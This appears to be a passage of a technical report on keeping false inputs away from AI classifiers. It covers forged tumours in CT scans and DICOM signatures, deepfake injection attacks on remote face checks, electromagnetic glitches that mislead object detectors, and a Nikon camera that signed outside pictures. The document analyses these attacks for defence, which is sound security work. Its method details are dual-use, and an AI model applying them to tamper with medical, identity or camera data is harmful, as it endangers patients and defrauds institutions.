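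In the second trial, the researchers told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. These percentages are imprecise because they represent only 9 of 15 readings and 13 of 15. The warning probably helped against added tumours, which a suspicious reader can examine, but it hardly helped against removals, which leave nothing to see. The radiologists also called some genuine tumours fake, a mistake that in practice may leave a real cancer untreated.

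More recent evidence also suggests that careful looking is not a reliable check. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in which 17 radiologists viewed real X-rays and ones made entirely by ChatGPT. Only 41% noticed the artificial images before being told about them. Once told, the radiologists distinguished real from artificial with 75% accuracy on average, and their years of experience made no difference. Identifying these fully generated, flat images is a different task from spotting a change to part of a real patient's scan.

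### Replaced content and small perturbations

The CT-GAN attack replaces part of a scan, and the false tumour it inserts is as visible to doctors as it is to software. A classifier that reports cancer is correct about the altered image, but the image no longer matches the patient. Training the classifier to withstand small perturbations would therefore not help. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the classifier.

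Medical classifiers are also vulnerable to small perturbations that a doctor would not notice. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) summarises work by Finlayson and colleagues, who found that perturbations could reverse the diagnoses of classifiers for chest X-rays and skin images. It criticises much of the later research for reporting mainly how often attacks succeed, which does not show how visible the changes are.

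*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) asked clinicians to read altered X-rays to test whether the changes were visible. The attack uses a text-guided image generator and adjusts the numerical form of the text, rather than the pixels directly, until the generated X-ray misleads the classifier. The clinicians' reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images when the classifier had two answers to choose from, and for 73.8% when it had to distinguish several diseases. In the second case, about a quarter of the altered images also changed the clinicians' reading, so their medical content had changed.

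If a radiologist reads every scan independently, an attack that misleads only the classifier produces a disagreement that somebody can investigate. The danger is greater where the classifier's output determines which scans a radiologist reads first, or which can go unread.

A digital signature exposes all of these alterations, because each of them changes pixel values that the signature covers.

### What DICOM's protections would have stopped

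The DICOM standard has long included the tools needed to protect scans from alteration. It added rules for using TLS in 2000 and for digital signatures in 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020).

If TLS had been set up properly on both of the scanner's connections, the researchers' device could not have read the scans or changed them unnoticed. The hospital used TLS 1.2 for one connection, and that version also has modes that detect changes without hiding the content. The scan sent over that connection was readable, but this doesn't prove that an attacker could have altered it unnoticed. The copy sent to the web viewer had no such protection.

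TLS protects a scan only while it travels between two computers. The archive receives an ordinary file, which an intruder on the server can alter. A digital signature stays in the file's header with the signer's certificate, so every later recipient can check the signature. The security part of the standard, DICOM (2024), describes the scanner's signature as a "lifetime data integrity check" on the pixels. Mirsky and colleagues consider this signature the best way to detect their own attack.

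| Where the attacker alters the scan | TLS | Scanner's signature |
|---|---|---|
| On the cable between scanner and archive | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| On the archive server | No effect | Exposes the change |
| In the viewing software, after it has checked the signature | No effect | No effect |
| On the scanner's PC, before signing | No effect | No effect |

Signing a scan protects against tampering only where the signature is checked. If the radiologist's viewer checks signatures but the classifier fetches its own copy from the archive without checking the signature, an altered scan can still cause the classifier to give a wrong result.

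The recipient also has to reject unsigned scans. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that where a hospital uses both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can delete the signature from an altered image. A hospital therefore gains little from signatures until it knows which of its scanners sign their images and treats any unsigned scan from those scanners as suspect.

Digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the pixels, are harder to remove. But they degrade the image, and nobody has standardised them for medical use. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a network trained on images with and without watermarks could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

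A valid signature doesn't rule out all tampering. The minimum that DICOM sets for a scanner's signature includes the pixels and the examination's identifiers but not the patient's name. Unless the manufacturer signs more than the minimum, an attacker could put one patient's name on another's genuine scan. If each slice has its own file and signature, an attacker could also delete the slices that show a tumour. The remaining signatures would still be valid, so the software needs to check that the series is complete.

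### Why few hospitals use them

Encryption and digital signatures are both optional. Mirsky and colleagues asked the hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, why the traffic was readable. The company replied that its customers did not encrypt traffic inside the PACS because "it is not common practice". Some suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen a PACS that used them.

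Eichelberg and colleagues describe a deadlock between hospitals and manufacturers. Very few scanners can encrypt or sign, and a hospital gains little by asking for these features in one new machine when the rest of its equipment lacks them, so manufacturers see little demand. A hospital can add encryption to older equipment with a *gateway*, a small computer that receives the scans and forwards them over TLS. Researchers have proposed a similar device that signs scans, though it would leave the short connection between scanner and gateway unprotected.

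Managing the keys is harder, because every device needs a private key, a certificate and a list of which other certificates to trust, and somebody has to renew the certificates before they expire. In 2020, no widely accepted standard existed for doing this across a PACS with equipment from many manufacturers. Signatures also lose their value after a few years, as certificates expire and computers get faster, while hospitals may need the scans for much longer. Re-signing a large archive is impractical, according to Eichelberg and colleagues. A trusted outside service can instead confirm that a signature existed on a given date, though that confirmation also needs renewing eventually.

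The old assumption that a hospital's internal network is safe can fail badly. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a study by Huq and Alves for the security company Trend Micro, used internet scans from November and December 2025 to count 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone online could reach. Only five of them used the network port reserved for DICOM over TLS.

Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, ran their own internet scan in January 2026 and took more care to exclude decoys, which security researchers set up to observe attackers. They found 6,646 apparent DICOM services and discarded 2,625 as decoys or other noise. Another 42 refused the connection. The remaining 3,979 accepted it without a login, and none used encryption. Of these, 112 answered on the port reserved for TLS, so the port number, which Huq and Alves relied on, does not reliably show whether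 a server uses encryption. Yaben and colleagues warned the operators, but little changed.

For ethical reasons, the researchers sent only a harmless test command and did not try to read or store any scans. They presume that a service which accepts this command from a stranger would also accept others, including the command to store a new scan. That is plausible, but the study doesn't establish how many archives would accept a false scan. Both studies concern access and encryption, so neither reports how many archives hold signed images. RSNA still recommends signing images automatically at capture, which suggests that this was not routine in early 2026.

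### Compromised scanners, insiders and legitimate edits

An attacker who controls the scanner's PC can alter the scan before it is signed. This is realistic, since Mirsky and colleagues cite several published vulnerabilities in CT scanners and note that hospitals rarely update the software on these machines. Attestation would help only if the hospital kept the PC's software up to date.

Insiders are a different problem because they may be authorized to sign. DICOM (2026) provides a second kind of signature, for the technician or physician who approves an image, which shows that the pixels haven't changed since that person saw them. A dishonest technician could alter a scan and approve it, but this fails if the hospital also requires the scanner's signature, because the alteration invalidates that signature and the technician doesn't have the scanner's key. But service engineers typically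 install that key, and one who kept a copy could sign any image in the scanner's name. The approval signature would at least identify whose key was used to approve the false scan, which may deter some insiders and would help an investigation.

Honest staff can also invalidate signatures. Before sharing scans for research, a hospital removes names and other personal details from the headers, and sometimes from the picture itself, since most ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the image. Compressing a scan to save space can also change its pixels. DICOM (2026) requires archives that want to keep signatures valid to return every value bit for bit as received, keep items in their original order and remove nothing. They may add information if it doesn't affect the existing signatures.

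The minimum signature may leave out the patient's name deliberately, so that a clerk can correct a misspelling without invalidating the signature. But an attacker can change the name just as easily. Signing the name would prevent the attack, but it would also make every correction look like tampering. A hospital could deal with this by having the correction software check the old signature, then sign the new version with its own key. Anyone who reads the scan afterwards would have to trust that software as well as the scanner, and an attacker who took over the software could use it to sign false scans.

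## Identity checks fed by a virtual camera

A hospital owns its scanners and wants true pictures from them, but in a remote identity check the camera belongs to the person being checked. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and government offices let people register from home by photographing an identity document and then filming their own face. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "cross-side" for one common design, in which an app on the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. Cryptography can protect the connection between the two, but it does little against an impostor who holds the phone and controls what the app receives.

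### False invoices in Shanghai

China's tax administration issues official invoices to track payments and detect evasion, so a false invoice can make a sale that never happened look real. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district charged two people surnamed Wu and Zhou over a scheme that had run since 2018. A shell company sold false invoices to clients. To issue them, someone had to pass a government-run platform's face check under other people's names.

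The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how a group used prepared videos to pass identity checks. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said that the phone's camera did not start during the check, and that the platform received the prepared video instead and accepted that the suspect was in front of the camera.

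According to the prosecutors' own account, which 袁 (2021) reported for a Shanghai newspaper in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, they came across the false videos while investigating the invoice fraud. The people who made the videos had used the same method to help others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. This suggests a service with several customers, including the invoice sellers. The offence was infringing citizens' personal information. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gives online prices for such services of 30 to 250 yuan, or about 5 to 38 US dollars.

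The reported sums are close, but they don't measure the same thing. According to the South China Morning Post, the false invoices were worth a total of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Biometric Update says the pair netted that amount. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, reports "losses of over $77 million", and the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), says the two fraudulently collected $77 million. An invoice's face value is different from both the seller's fee and the tax the state loses. The prosecutors' figure for the invoices' total value is the best founded, but it doesn't measure what anyone earned.

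AVID classifies the case under adversarial examples. That is right in the broad sense that someone made an input to mislead a trained model, but none of these accounts mentions a computed perturbation. The software may well have matched the faces correctly, since the face in the video did belong to the person named, but the identity check wrongly accepted that this person was present.

### In front of the sensor and behind it

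A *presentation attack* shows a false object, such as a mask or a screen, to a genuine sensor. An *injection attack* inserts false input into the data path behind the sensor, so the sensor need not record anything. The Shanghai fraud was an injection attack. If the suspects had held a tablet playing the same video up to the phone's camera, it would have been a presentation attack.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 identifies nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system, which recognises people by their bodies or behaviour. The tests in that series cover only Type 1 attacks, which are presented to the sensor. The European technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) covers Type 2 attacks, in which the attacker modifies the flow of data. It defines a biometric data injection attack as replacing the captured sample with another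 before the software extracts features from it. The sample can be a fingerprint or a voice recording as well as a face.

Someone who wears a mask has to appear in front of the camera again for every account. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider injection attacks far more scalable because they are easier to automate. Better defences at the sensor may also have encouraged injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the test laboratory CLR Labs, explains that good liveness detection easily recognises a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

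### Why a liveness check can accept a false feed

A *liveness check* is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. A passive check examines the picture for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a mask or the pixel grid of a screen. An active check requires the person to do something, such as turn their head or blink.

A passive check looks for signs of a presentation attack, such as a mask edge or screen grid. An injected video has neither, because nobody held anything up to a lens. If the attacker has a stolen recording of the customer's own earlier check, every pixel may be genuine and show a live person, and a single frame doesn't reveal its age. An active check with predictable prompts has the same weakness, because nodding, blinking and opening the mouth are such common requests that the Shanghai group could prepare all three in advance.

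In both cases the software draws a conclusion about a room from a stream of pixels and assumes that a camera in that room produced them. The first working draft of ISO's planned standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) states that an application cannot be certain its data come from the trusted capture device.

### A vendor's exercise and the available figures

ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes an attack by the in-house test team of iProov, an identity-verification company. MITRE dates the exercise to 2024 and its record to 7 November 2025, and iProov announced the publication in December 2025. The team made face-swapped video from publicly available pictures and fed it into a simulated registration with a financial app. They used an ordinary phone with an unmodified operating system. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*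 (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the app accepted the false identity and that the liveness check raised no alarm. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the duty of financial firms to establish who their customers are.) According to MITRE, the attack can evade both passive and active checks.

iProov (2025) called this confirmation of a "critical, high-risk vulnerability". The company sells a competing liveness check, and the published record neither names the product that failed nor gives the number of attempts. It is good evidence that the attack can work, and no evidence of how often it does. MITRE labels it an exercise, not an incident. A neighbouring record does count as an incident: in 2024, the security firm Cato found criminals selling a tool called ProKYC, which makes false identity documents and matching selfie videos to get past such checks.

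The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera injection tools found in criminal forums, chat channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and three of those could also send their output to a virtual camera. These counts come from the developers' descriptions, not direct tests. The injection tools cost up to about $3,000, and three were free. Most struggled to stay in sync with random prompts, and only one had partial success. They sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against modern verification software built into an app.

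This is only partly reassuring. The sample was small, the researchers did not try the tools against every commercial product, and face-swapping software has had well over a year to improve since they stopped collecting. They also expected injection attacks to increase.

Figures for how often injection attacks happen come mostly from vendors, and there seem to be no comparable independent ones. The World Economic Forum cites iProov for a 783% rise in 2024, to nearly nine times the previous year's number, and Jumio for an 88% rise in 2025. Without the underlying counts, these percentages don't show how many attacks there were. A vendor that improves its detector will also record more attacks even if the actual number stays the same, and no count includes the attacks that succeed unnoticed.

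### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

The European specification defines an *injection attack method* as the technique for replacing the camera's data, such as using a virtual webcam, and an *injection attack instrument* as the false sample itself, such as a deepfake video. An *attack type* combines a method with a class of instruments, so the same deepfake sent by two different methods counts as two types.

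The separation is useful because defences divide in the same way. Software that recognises a virtual webcam can block any video sent through it, but not a false video that arrives by another route. Checking for an unnatural blur around the mouth works on any route, but it won't catch a genuine recording, which has no such blur.

A laboratory can test the injection detector alone or the full system, including face comparison. It carries out attacks and also has genuine users go through the check, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. When an attack succeeds, the laboratory rates the time, expertise, equipment, access and product knowledge needed both to find the weakness and to exploit it.

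Under ISO's draft, which builds on the European text, the evaluator must try at least 10 attack types and counts an attack as exploited if it works at least once more after the first success. A product fails if it wrongly rejects too many genuine users, with 15% given as an example limit. An attack rated as harder than the level under test doesn't affect the result. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a test laboratory's sponsored article in Biometric Update, puts the limits at 39 points for the "substantial" level and 49 for "high", though the laboratory's expert was quoting from memory.

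A product can therefore pass even though one of the laboratory's attacks defeated it, if that attack took enough effort. As face-swapping software becomes easier to use, an attack that once needed an expert loses points and may fall within the level, so a product that passed in 2025 could later fail the same test.

CEN leaves presentation attacks to the older standard, so a buyer needs both kinds of test. It also excludes attacks at other points of the system and false samples that the system rejects only because of their poor quality. Most importantly, the laboratory does not evaluate how well a manufacturer has implemented cryptographic mechanisms such as *secure elements*, the protected chips that hold keys. A phone app could therefore do well in this test and still store its signing key insecurely.

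### The 2026 edition and the international standard

The "2026 edition" of CEN/TS 18099 is a Swedish national publication that appears to change nothing in the 2024 text. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) was approved on 16 February 2026, is marked as edition 1, and has the same scope as the 2024 text. National standards bodies adopt European documents under their own numbers and dates. Germany did so in February 2025 with DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), which names the 2024 document in its title, and Slovenia published an identical text the same month. These adoptions also explain why the trade press sometimes cites a 2025 edition. In May 2026, a standards shop still listed CEN's 2024 document as the latest edition.

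CEN approved the document in October 2024 for provisional use, for an initial three years, and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European Standard. That consultation is due about now, and a real revision may follow.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a draft. Members voted to start the project in December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, and ISO gave it to a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees. The group circulated its first working draft in April 2025 and closed the comment period on 6 June. A year later, ISO still listed the project at that stage. In July 2026, Biometric Update reported that discussions were continuing about a minimum list of attack methods and how to weight them by difficulty. The iBeta article mentions publication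 in 2027, but that date is only planned.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has acted before ISO. Biometric Update reports that ETSI's technical specification for identity verification services, TS 119 461, already requires injection testing with documented evidence.

### Defences on a phone that the attacker owns

The owner of a hospital scanner and the recipient of its data both want only genuine data to be signed. A phone's owner may want false frames signed, and can use the phone's software to pass them to the signing chip. Every measure that runs on the phone has some version of this problem.

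**App and device attestation** provides signed evidence about the phone's software, which can show that the app is the original and that nobody has *rooted* the phone (taken full control of its operating system). Checking for rooting is worthwhile because half of the eight injection tools in the World Economic Forum study required it. The other half were said to work without it, though some left recognisable traces. iProov's team used an unrooted phone, so a check would have correctly found the operating system intact but would not have exposed the false video. A strict policy also locks out honest people who have modified their phones.

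Attestation would help much more if it extended to the camera, with the sensor signing each frame and the server checking the signature. Experts cited by Biometric Update think it is technically possible to attest a camera's internal software but don't expect this to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection, and a bank that required it today would have to turn away most of its applicants.

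The app or web page can try to detect a virtual camera by checking for suspicious camera names, newly installed drivers or duplicate devices. This catches careless attackers, and the World Economic Forum found that most tools hid themselves poorly. But three of the eight tools installed their virtual camera at the level of the operating system, where every program sees it as an ordinary device. The check also runs on the attacker's machine, so its result is only as trustworthy as the software that reports it. Some attackers use hardware that imitates a camera, which leaves no suspicious program to find. Honest people also install virtual cameras for video calls, so finding one does not prove an attack.

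A phone is harder to manipulate with a virtual camera than a computer is, according to ISO, and an app can access more of the phone's sensors than a web page can. An operator who accepts registrations only through an app therefore gains some protection, but loses customers who want to use a computer.

An identity check can give the user a random prompt, so that the video must contain a response nobody could have known beforehand. A receiver can require a random number in a camera's next tag for the same reason. ISO recommends that the server choose the prompts and send them encrypted, and suggests having more than a hundred possible sequences.

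Five movements in random order give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sequences. An attacker with a single prepared video has a 1 in 120 chance, or 0.8%, of matching the requested sequence. With ten attempts at the same check, the chance rises to about 8%, so the operator must limit retries. A limit per person doesn't stop a criminal with 1,000 stolen identities, who can try each once and expect about eight to get through. Using more movements, or unusual ones, lowers the attacker's odds.

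The calculation covers only videos made beforehand. How a random prompt affects the different instruments in ISO's draft depends on when the attacker makes them:

| Instrument | Example | Effect of an unpredictable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | A recording of the victim | Fails unless it happens to contain the right response |
| Modified in advance | A prepared deepfake | Fails unless the attacker guessed the sequence |
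| Modified live | A face swap during the check | Can follow the prompt, with possible delays and visual faults |

In a live face swap, the impostor performs the requested movement while software replaces their face with the victim's. Because the video is fresh and the response is correct, the check can rely only on flaws in the swap, such as a delay after the prompt or a face that changes shape when a hand passes in front of it. Current tools have these flaws, but the flaws will shrink as the attacker's software improves.

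Some challenges are directed at the camera instead of the person. The server may tell the camera to change focus, or make the screen flash and look for the reflection on the skin. A live face swap then has to reproduce the optical effect as well as the movement, and only two of the 17 tools in the World Economic Forum study handled difficult lighting with any sophistication. An app can also compare the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. This makes the attack harder, but the readings can't be trusted because they also come from the attacker's phone.

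Stricter checks turn away more honest people. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. The vendor chose to advertise these figures, and the summary doesn't give the number of attempts. If the figures are accurate and a million people apply, 1,000 of them attackers, the system stops all 1,000 but also rejects about 13,000 honest applicants, so around 93% of its rejections are wrong. The operator then needs staff or a further check to review the rejections, and an attacker will try to persuade whoever reviews them.

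**Dedicated capture hardware.** An operator can also choose the camera itself by requiring applicants to use a terminal in a bank branch or government office. The camera then belongs to someone who wants genuine pictures, so a tag on every frame protects them on the way to the server. An impostor has to appear in person and attempt a presentation attack, which is slower and riskier, especially if staff are watching. The connection still needs protection. Experts in Biometric Update warn that border control systems, though well guarded at the sensor, may be open to injection because they increasingly depend on digital transmission.

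The advantage mostly disappears if the operator mails the camera to the applicant's home, where an attacker can take it apart or leave it intact and point it at a screen. A terminal in an office avoids this but gives up the convenience of a remote check, so it suits infrequent, high-stakes decisions. A tax office could reasonably ask for one visit before a new company issues its first large invoices.

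## Pictures falsified before the camera signs them

A camera that signs its pictures keeps out injected video only if the pictures are still correct when it signs them, because the signature exposes only changes made afterward.

### From the lens to the file

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *GlitchHiker*, describe how a typical camera captures, transmits and processes an image. In a little more detail, the steps are:

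1. **Lens.** It focuses light from the scene onto the sensor.
2. **Pixel array.** Each pixel turns light into an electrical signal. A filter over the pixel lets through only red, green or blue, so every pixel measures a single colour.
3. **Readout.** Circuits in the sensor amplify these signals and convert them into numbers, usually one line of pixels after another.
4. **Link.** A short cable or a set of tracks on a circuit board carries the lines to the image processor. Most cameras use an interface called CSI-2, which comes from an industry group, the MIPI Alliance.
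5. **Image processor.** It estimates the two missing colours of each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, a step called *demosaicing*. It then corrects the colour balance and may reduce noise and compress the picture.
6. **Output.** The camera saves the finished file or sends it on.

A tag is a calculation on numbers, so no camera can compute one over light or electrical charge. The earliest place a camera can compute a tag is on the sensor chip, straight after readout. The other obvious place is after the image processor, when the camera has a file to save. Photographers need a tag on the finished picture because that is what they want to publish.

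The sensor's tag can't verify the finished file, because demosaicing changes nearly every value. To protect the image throughout, the image processor has to check the sensor's tag, process the image and sign the result with its own key. Whoever receives the picture then has to trust the image processor as well as the sensor.

### Interference on the way to the image processor

A changing electromagnetic field creates a voltage in any wire it passes through. CSI-2 guards against this by sending each signal over a pair of wires and measuring the difference between their voltages, so a disturbance that raises both equally cancels out. Jiang and colleagues found that a strong field affects the two wires slightly differently, and that difference is enough to corrupt the data.

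They traced what happened next on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, with a camera attached. Its receiver detected the errors using a checksum sent with the data and discarded the damaged lines. It then wrote the next good line where the missing one should have been, so everything below moved up.

A missing line changes the colours below it because the colour filters alternate between lines of blue and green pixels and lines of green and red. After a single missing line, the image processor treats green pixels as red or blue, and red and blue pixels as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the rest of the picture turns purple. If another line goes missing further down, the colours return to normal below it, leaving a purple stripe across the picture. Two adjacent missing lines produce no stripe because the filter pattern realigns immediately.

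The attacker can choose where the stripe appears by timing the pulse, because the sensor sends its lines from top to bottom. At 30 frames a second, each frame takes 33.3 milliseconds, so a pulse 8.3 milliseconds after the start lands about a quarter of the way down. The attacker can tell when each frame starts from the camera's faint emissions.

Jiang and colleagues produced such stripes on all eight cameras they tried, including two dashboard cameras, an internet camera, a door-entry system and a phone. To measure the effect, they showed 100 street pictures on a monitor to three of the cameras and passed the results to four *object detectors*, programs that find the objects in a picture and classify each one. A *hiding attack* makes a detector miss a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes it report one that isn't there. One stripe per picture had these effects, averaged over the three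 cameras:

| Detector | Any of these errors | Object hidden | False object | Object given a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLO v4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLO v5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

In a similar test with two face detectors, the attack succeeded 80.4% and 76.3% of the time, mostly by hiding faces.

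These rates overstate the danger, because an attack counted as a success if any single object in the picture vanished, appeared or changed its label, and the attacker could not choose which. Jiang and colleagues also tried to target particular objects by simulating stripes on recorded pictures and searching for the most effective ones. They hid a chosen truck and made the detector label a traffic light as a stop sign, but only under ideal conditions. Slight colour differences between the simulated and real stripes could change the detector's output.

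The attack is also limited by distance. In the laboratory, its range was between 1.5 and 8.2 centimetres depending on the camera, and a directional antenna extended this to just over 30 centimetres. That is too short to attack a passing car from the pavement, but someone who has a few minutes alone with the car, for instance at a car wash, could do it. The researchers fooled Faster R-CNN with a small device that cost less than $40 to build and was stuck to the back of a dashboard camera.

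### Interference with the sensor itself

Interference on the link leaves evidence because the data arrive damaged, but interference with the sensor's analogue circuits may leave none, since the signal has not yet been converted into numbers that a checksum could cover.

In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021), Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used electromagnetic waves to alter images from CCD sensors, an older type still common in scientific and industrial cameras. The waves added fine, controlled disturbances to the analogue signal after the pixels had measured the light but before the readout had turned it into numbers. The researchers attributed the weakness to the architecture of CCD sensors and tested two CMOS sensors, the type most consumer cameras use, to support that explanation. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*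 (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reports a previously unknown effect on CMOS sensors that also arises in the analogue stage and does not trigger the usual digital integrity checks.

Light can do something similar. Many CMOS sensors have a *rolling shutter*, which exposes the lines of an image one after another. A lamp or laser that flickers fast enough lights up some lines and leaves others dark, so the camera records stripes where a person sees a steady glow. This does not work on a CCD sensor, which exposes every line at once. The attacker also needs a clear line of sight to the camera, as Köhler and colleagues point out, whereas radio waves pass through a plastic housing.

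Sound can blur a camera's picture by disturbing its image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with a tiny mechanical sensor and shifts the lens or the picture to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the sensor vibrate, so the stabiliser corrects for a movement that never happened. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which laser light and sound each misled computer vision software.

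In all of these cases, a tag computed on the sensor chip would be valid because it would cover exactly the numbers the readout produced, even though those numbers would be wrong.

### A Nikon camera signs a picture it did not take

Pictures could be falsified on the Nikon Z6III before the camera signed them, without any interference. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released version 2.00 of the camera's firmware, its built-in software, making it the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. The service was meant mainly for media organisations and for creators who need to show that their pictures are trustworthy. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under which a file carries a signed record of where a picture came from and how people have edited it.

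About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack got his Z6III to sign a picture that another camera had taken. He used the multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with a raw file (the sensor's data before processing) already on the memory card. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes, he moved the card to the Z6III from a camera that did not sign its pictures and selected a raw file on it as the first exposure. He took the second exposure with the lens cap on.

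He had set the overlay mode to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two exposures at each point. A black frame is never brighter, so the combined picture was the other camera's picture. The Z6III signed it, and an online verification tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, accepted it.

The cryptography worked, but the camera did not check whether the raw file used as the first exposure was authentic, as Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains. That first picture was a photograph of a screenshot, but Horshack later had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He encoded the image in Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a raw file from a second Z6III.

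Nikon has revealed little about the fault. Its notice of 5 September suspended the service without describing the problem, although PetaPixel considered the connection with multiple exposures almost certain (*Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users. In the email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon confirmed a "technical issue" with the function that records provenance. It said it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that pictures signed with them "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

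Nikon could hardly have done less, because a signature from those weeks does not show whether the picture came through the lens or from the memory card. But photographers who had used the service honestly also lost their proof of authenticity.

The revocation also worked only in part. A camera with a certificate already installed could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service, which would have removed the certificate. C2PA's software can check whether a certificate has been revoked, but the available verification tools left this check off by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. With the check on, they rejected the pictures. Horshack asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to make the check standard. Anyone who admits only signed photographs to a classifier would need to make sure the check is on.

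The service was still disabled a year later, on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) involve areas such as exposure, autofocus and lenses, and none involve signing or multiple exposures.

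A repair doesn't look difficult in principle. The camera could refuse to sign multiple exposures, or sign them only if every exposure has its own valid signature. Nikon would also have to examine every other function that can bring an outside picture into the camera or change one already there, which is probably harder than fixing the one Horshack found.

Signed records can also contain details that the camera cannot verify. Canon, which announced a similar system for news organisations in May 2026, warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. Canon's system adds timestamps from outside authorities, but an old picture timestamped today still looks new.

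### Photographing a screen or a print

Even a camera without faults will sign a photograph of a photograph. Someone can show any picture on a good screen, or print it, and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature is accurate, since the camera did take that photograph. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* says that C2PA mainly confirms that the record and the file belong together and come from a particular source, and does not prove that the picture shows reality.

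Object detectors seem to work even when the camera is filming a screen. In the GlitchHiker experiments, the cameras were pointed at a monitor the whole time, and the detectors found cars and people on it. A faint adversarial perturbation would have to survive the screen, the lens and the sensor, but a picture whose visible content is false doesn't depend on such faint detail.

Better signing software cannot detect a photograph of a screen, because light from a screen and light from a scene reach the sensor in the same way. The camera has to measure something else as well, and Sony uses depth. In *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony advertises a check that distinguishes a subject with depth from a picture on a display. News organisations could use a test version from July 2025, and Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony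 launches new image authenticity proof service*.

This makes the simplest forgery harder, but depth is only indirect evidence of a genuine scene. A scale model or a staged scene also has depth, and a genuine photograph of a poster or document has almost none. Sony's service also covers only still pictures, so it would not help a classifier that processes live video.

### Where protection of the camera link begins

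Cars need to protect live video between the sensor and the computer, and the MIPI Alliance released specifications for this in October 2024. *MIPI Camera Security Framework* (MIPI Alliance, 2024) describes the protection as "silicon to silicon". The sensor chip computes a MAC and sends it with the image data, and the chip that processes the data checks it. Bridges and other components in between can pass the data on but can't alter it undetected. The two ends also authenticate each other when they set up the connection, which exposes a counterfeit sensor.

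The manufacturer decides how much to protect. One option provides only a message authentication code (MAC) and suits sensors with little computing power, while another is faster and also allows encryption, but needs dedicated hardware. The sensor can send a tag for each frame or for smaller units. It can also protect all, part or none of a frame, and change this from one frame to the next. Partial protection saves power, but an attacker who knows which part is unprotected can put a perturbation there, so every pixel of a picture meant for a classifier should be protected.

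In December 2025, MIPI added a specification for the control channel, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. The car's computer uses this channel to send the sensor its settings. If the channel is unprotected, an attacker could change these settings to overexpose every frame. The MAC on the image data would still be valid because no pixel values would change in transit.

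The protected stretch runs "from pixel data source to data sink", as MIPI Alliance puts it, and the source is the sensor chip. Light, lens and analogue readout all come before it. The following table compares a tag made there with a signature on the finished file, assuming that the camera uses only one of the two:

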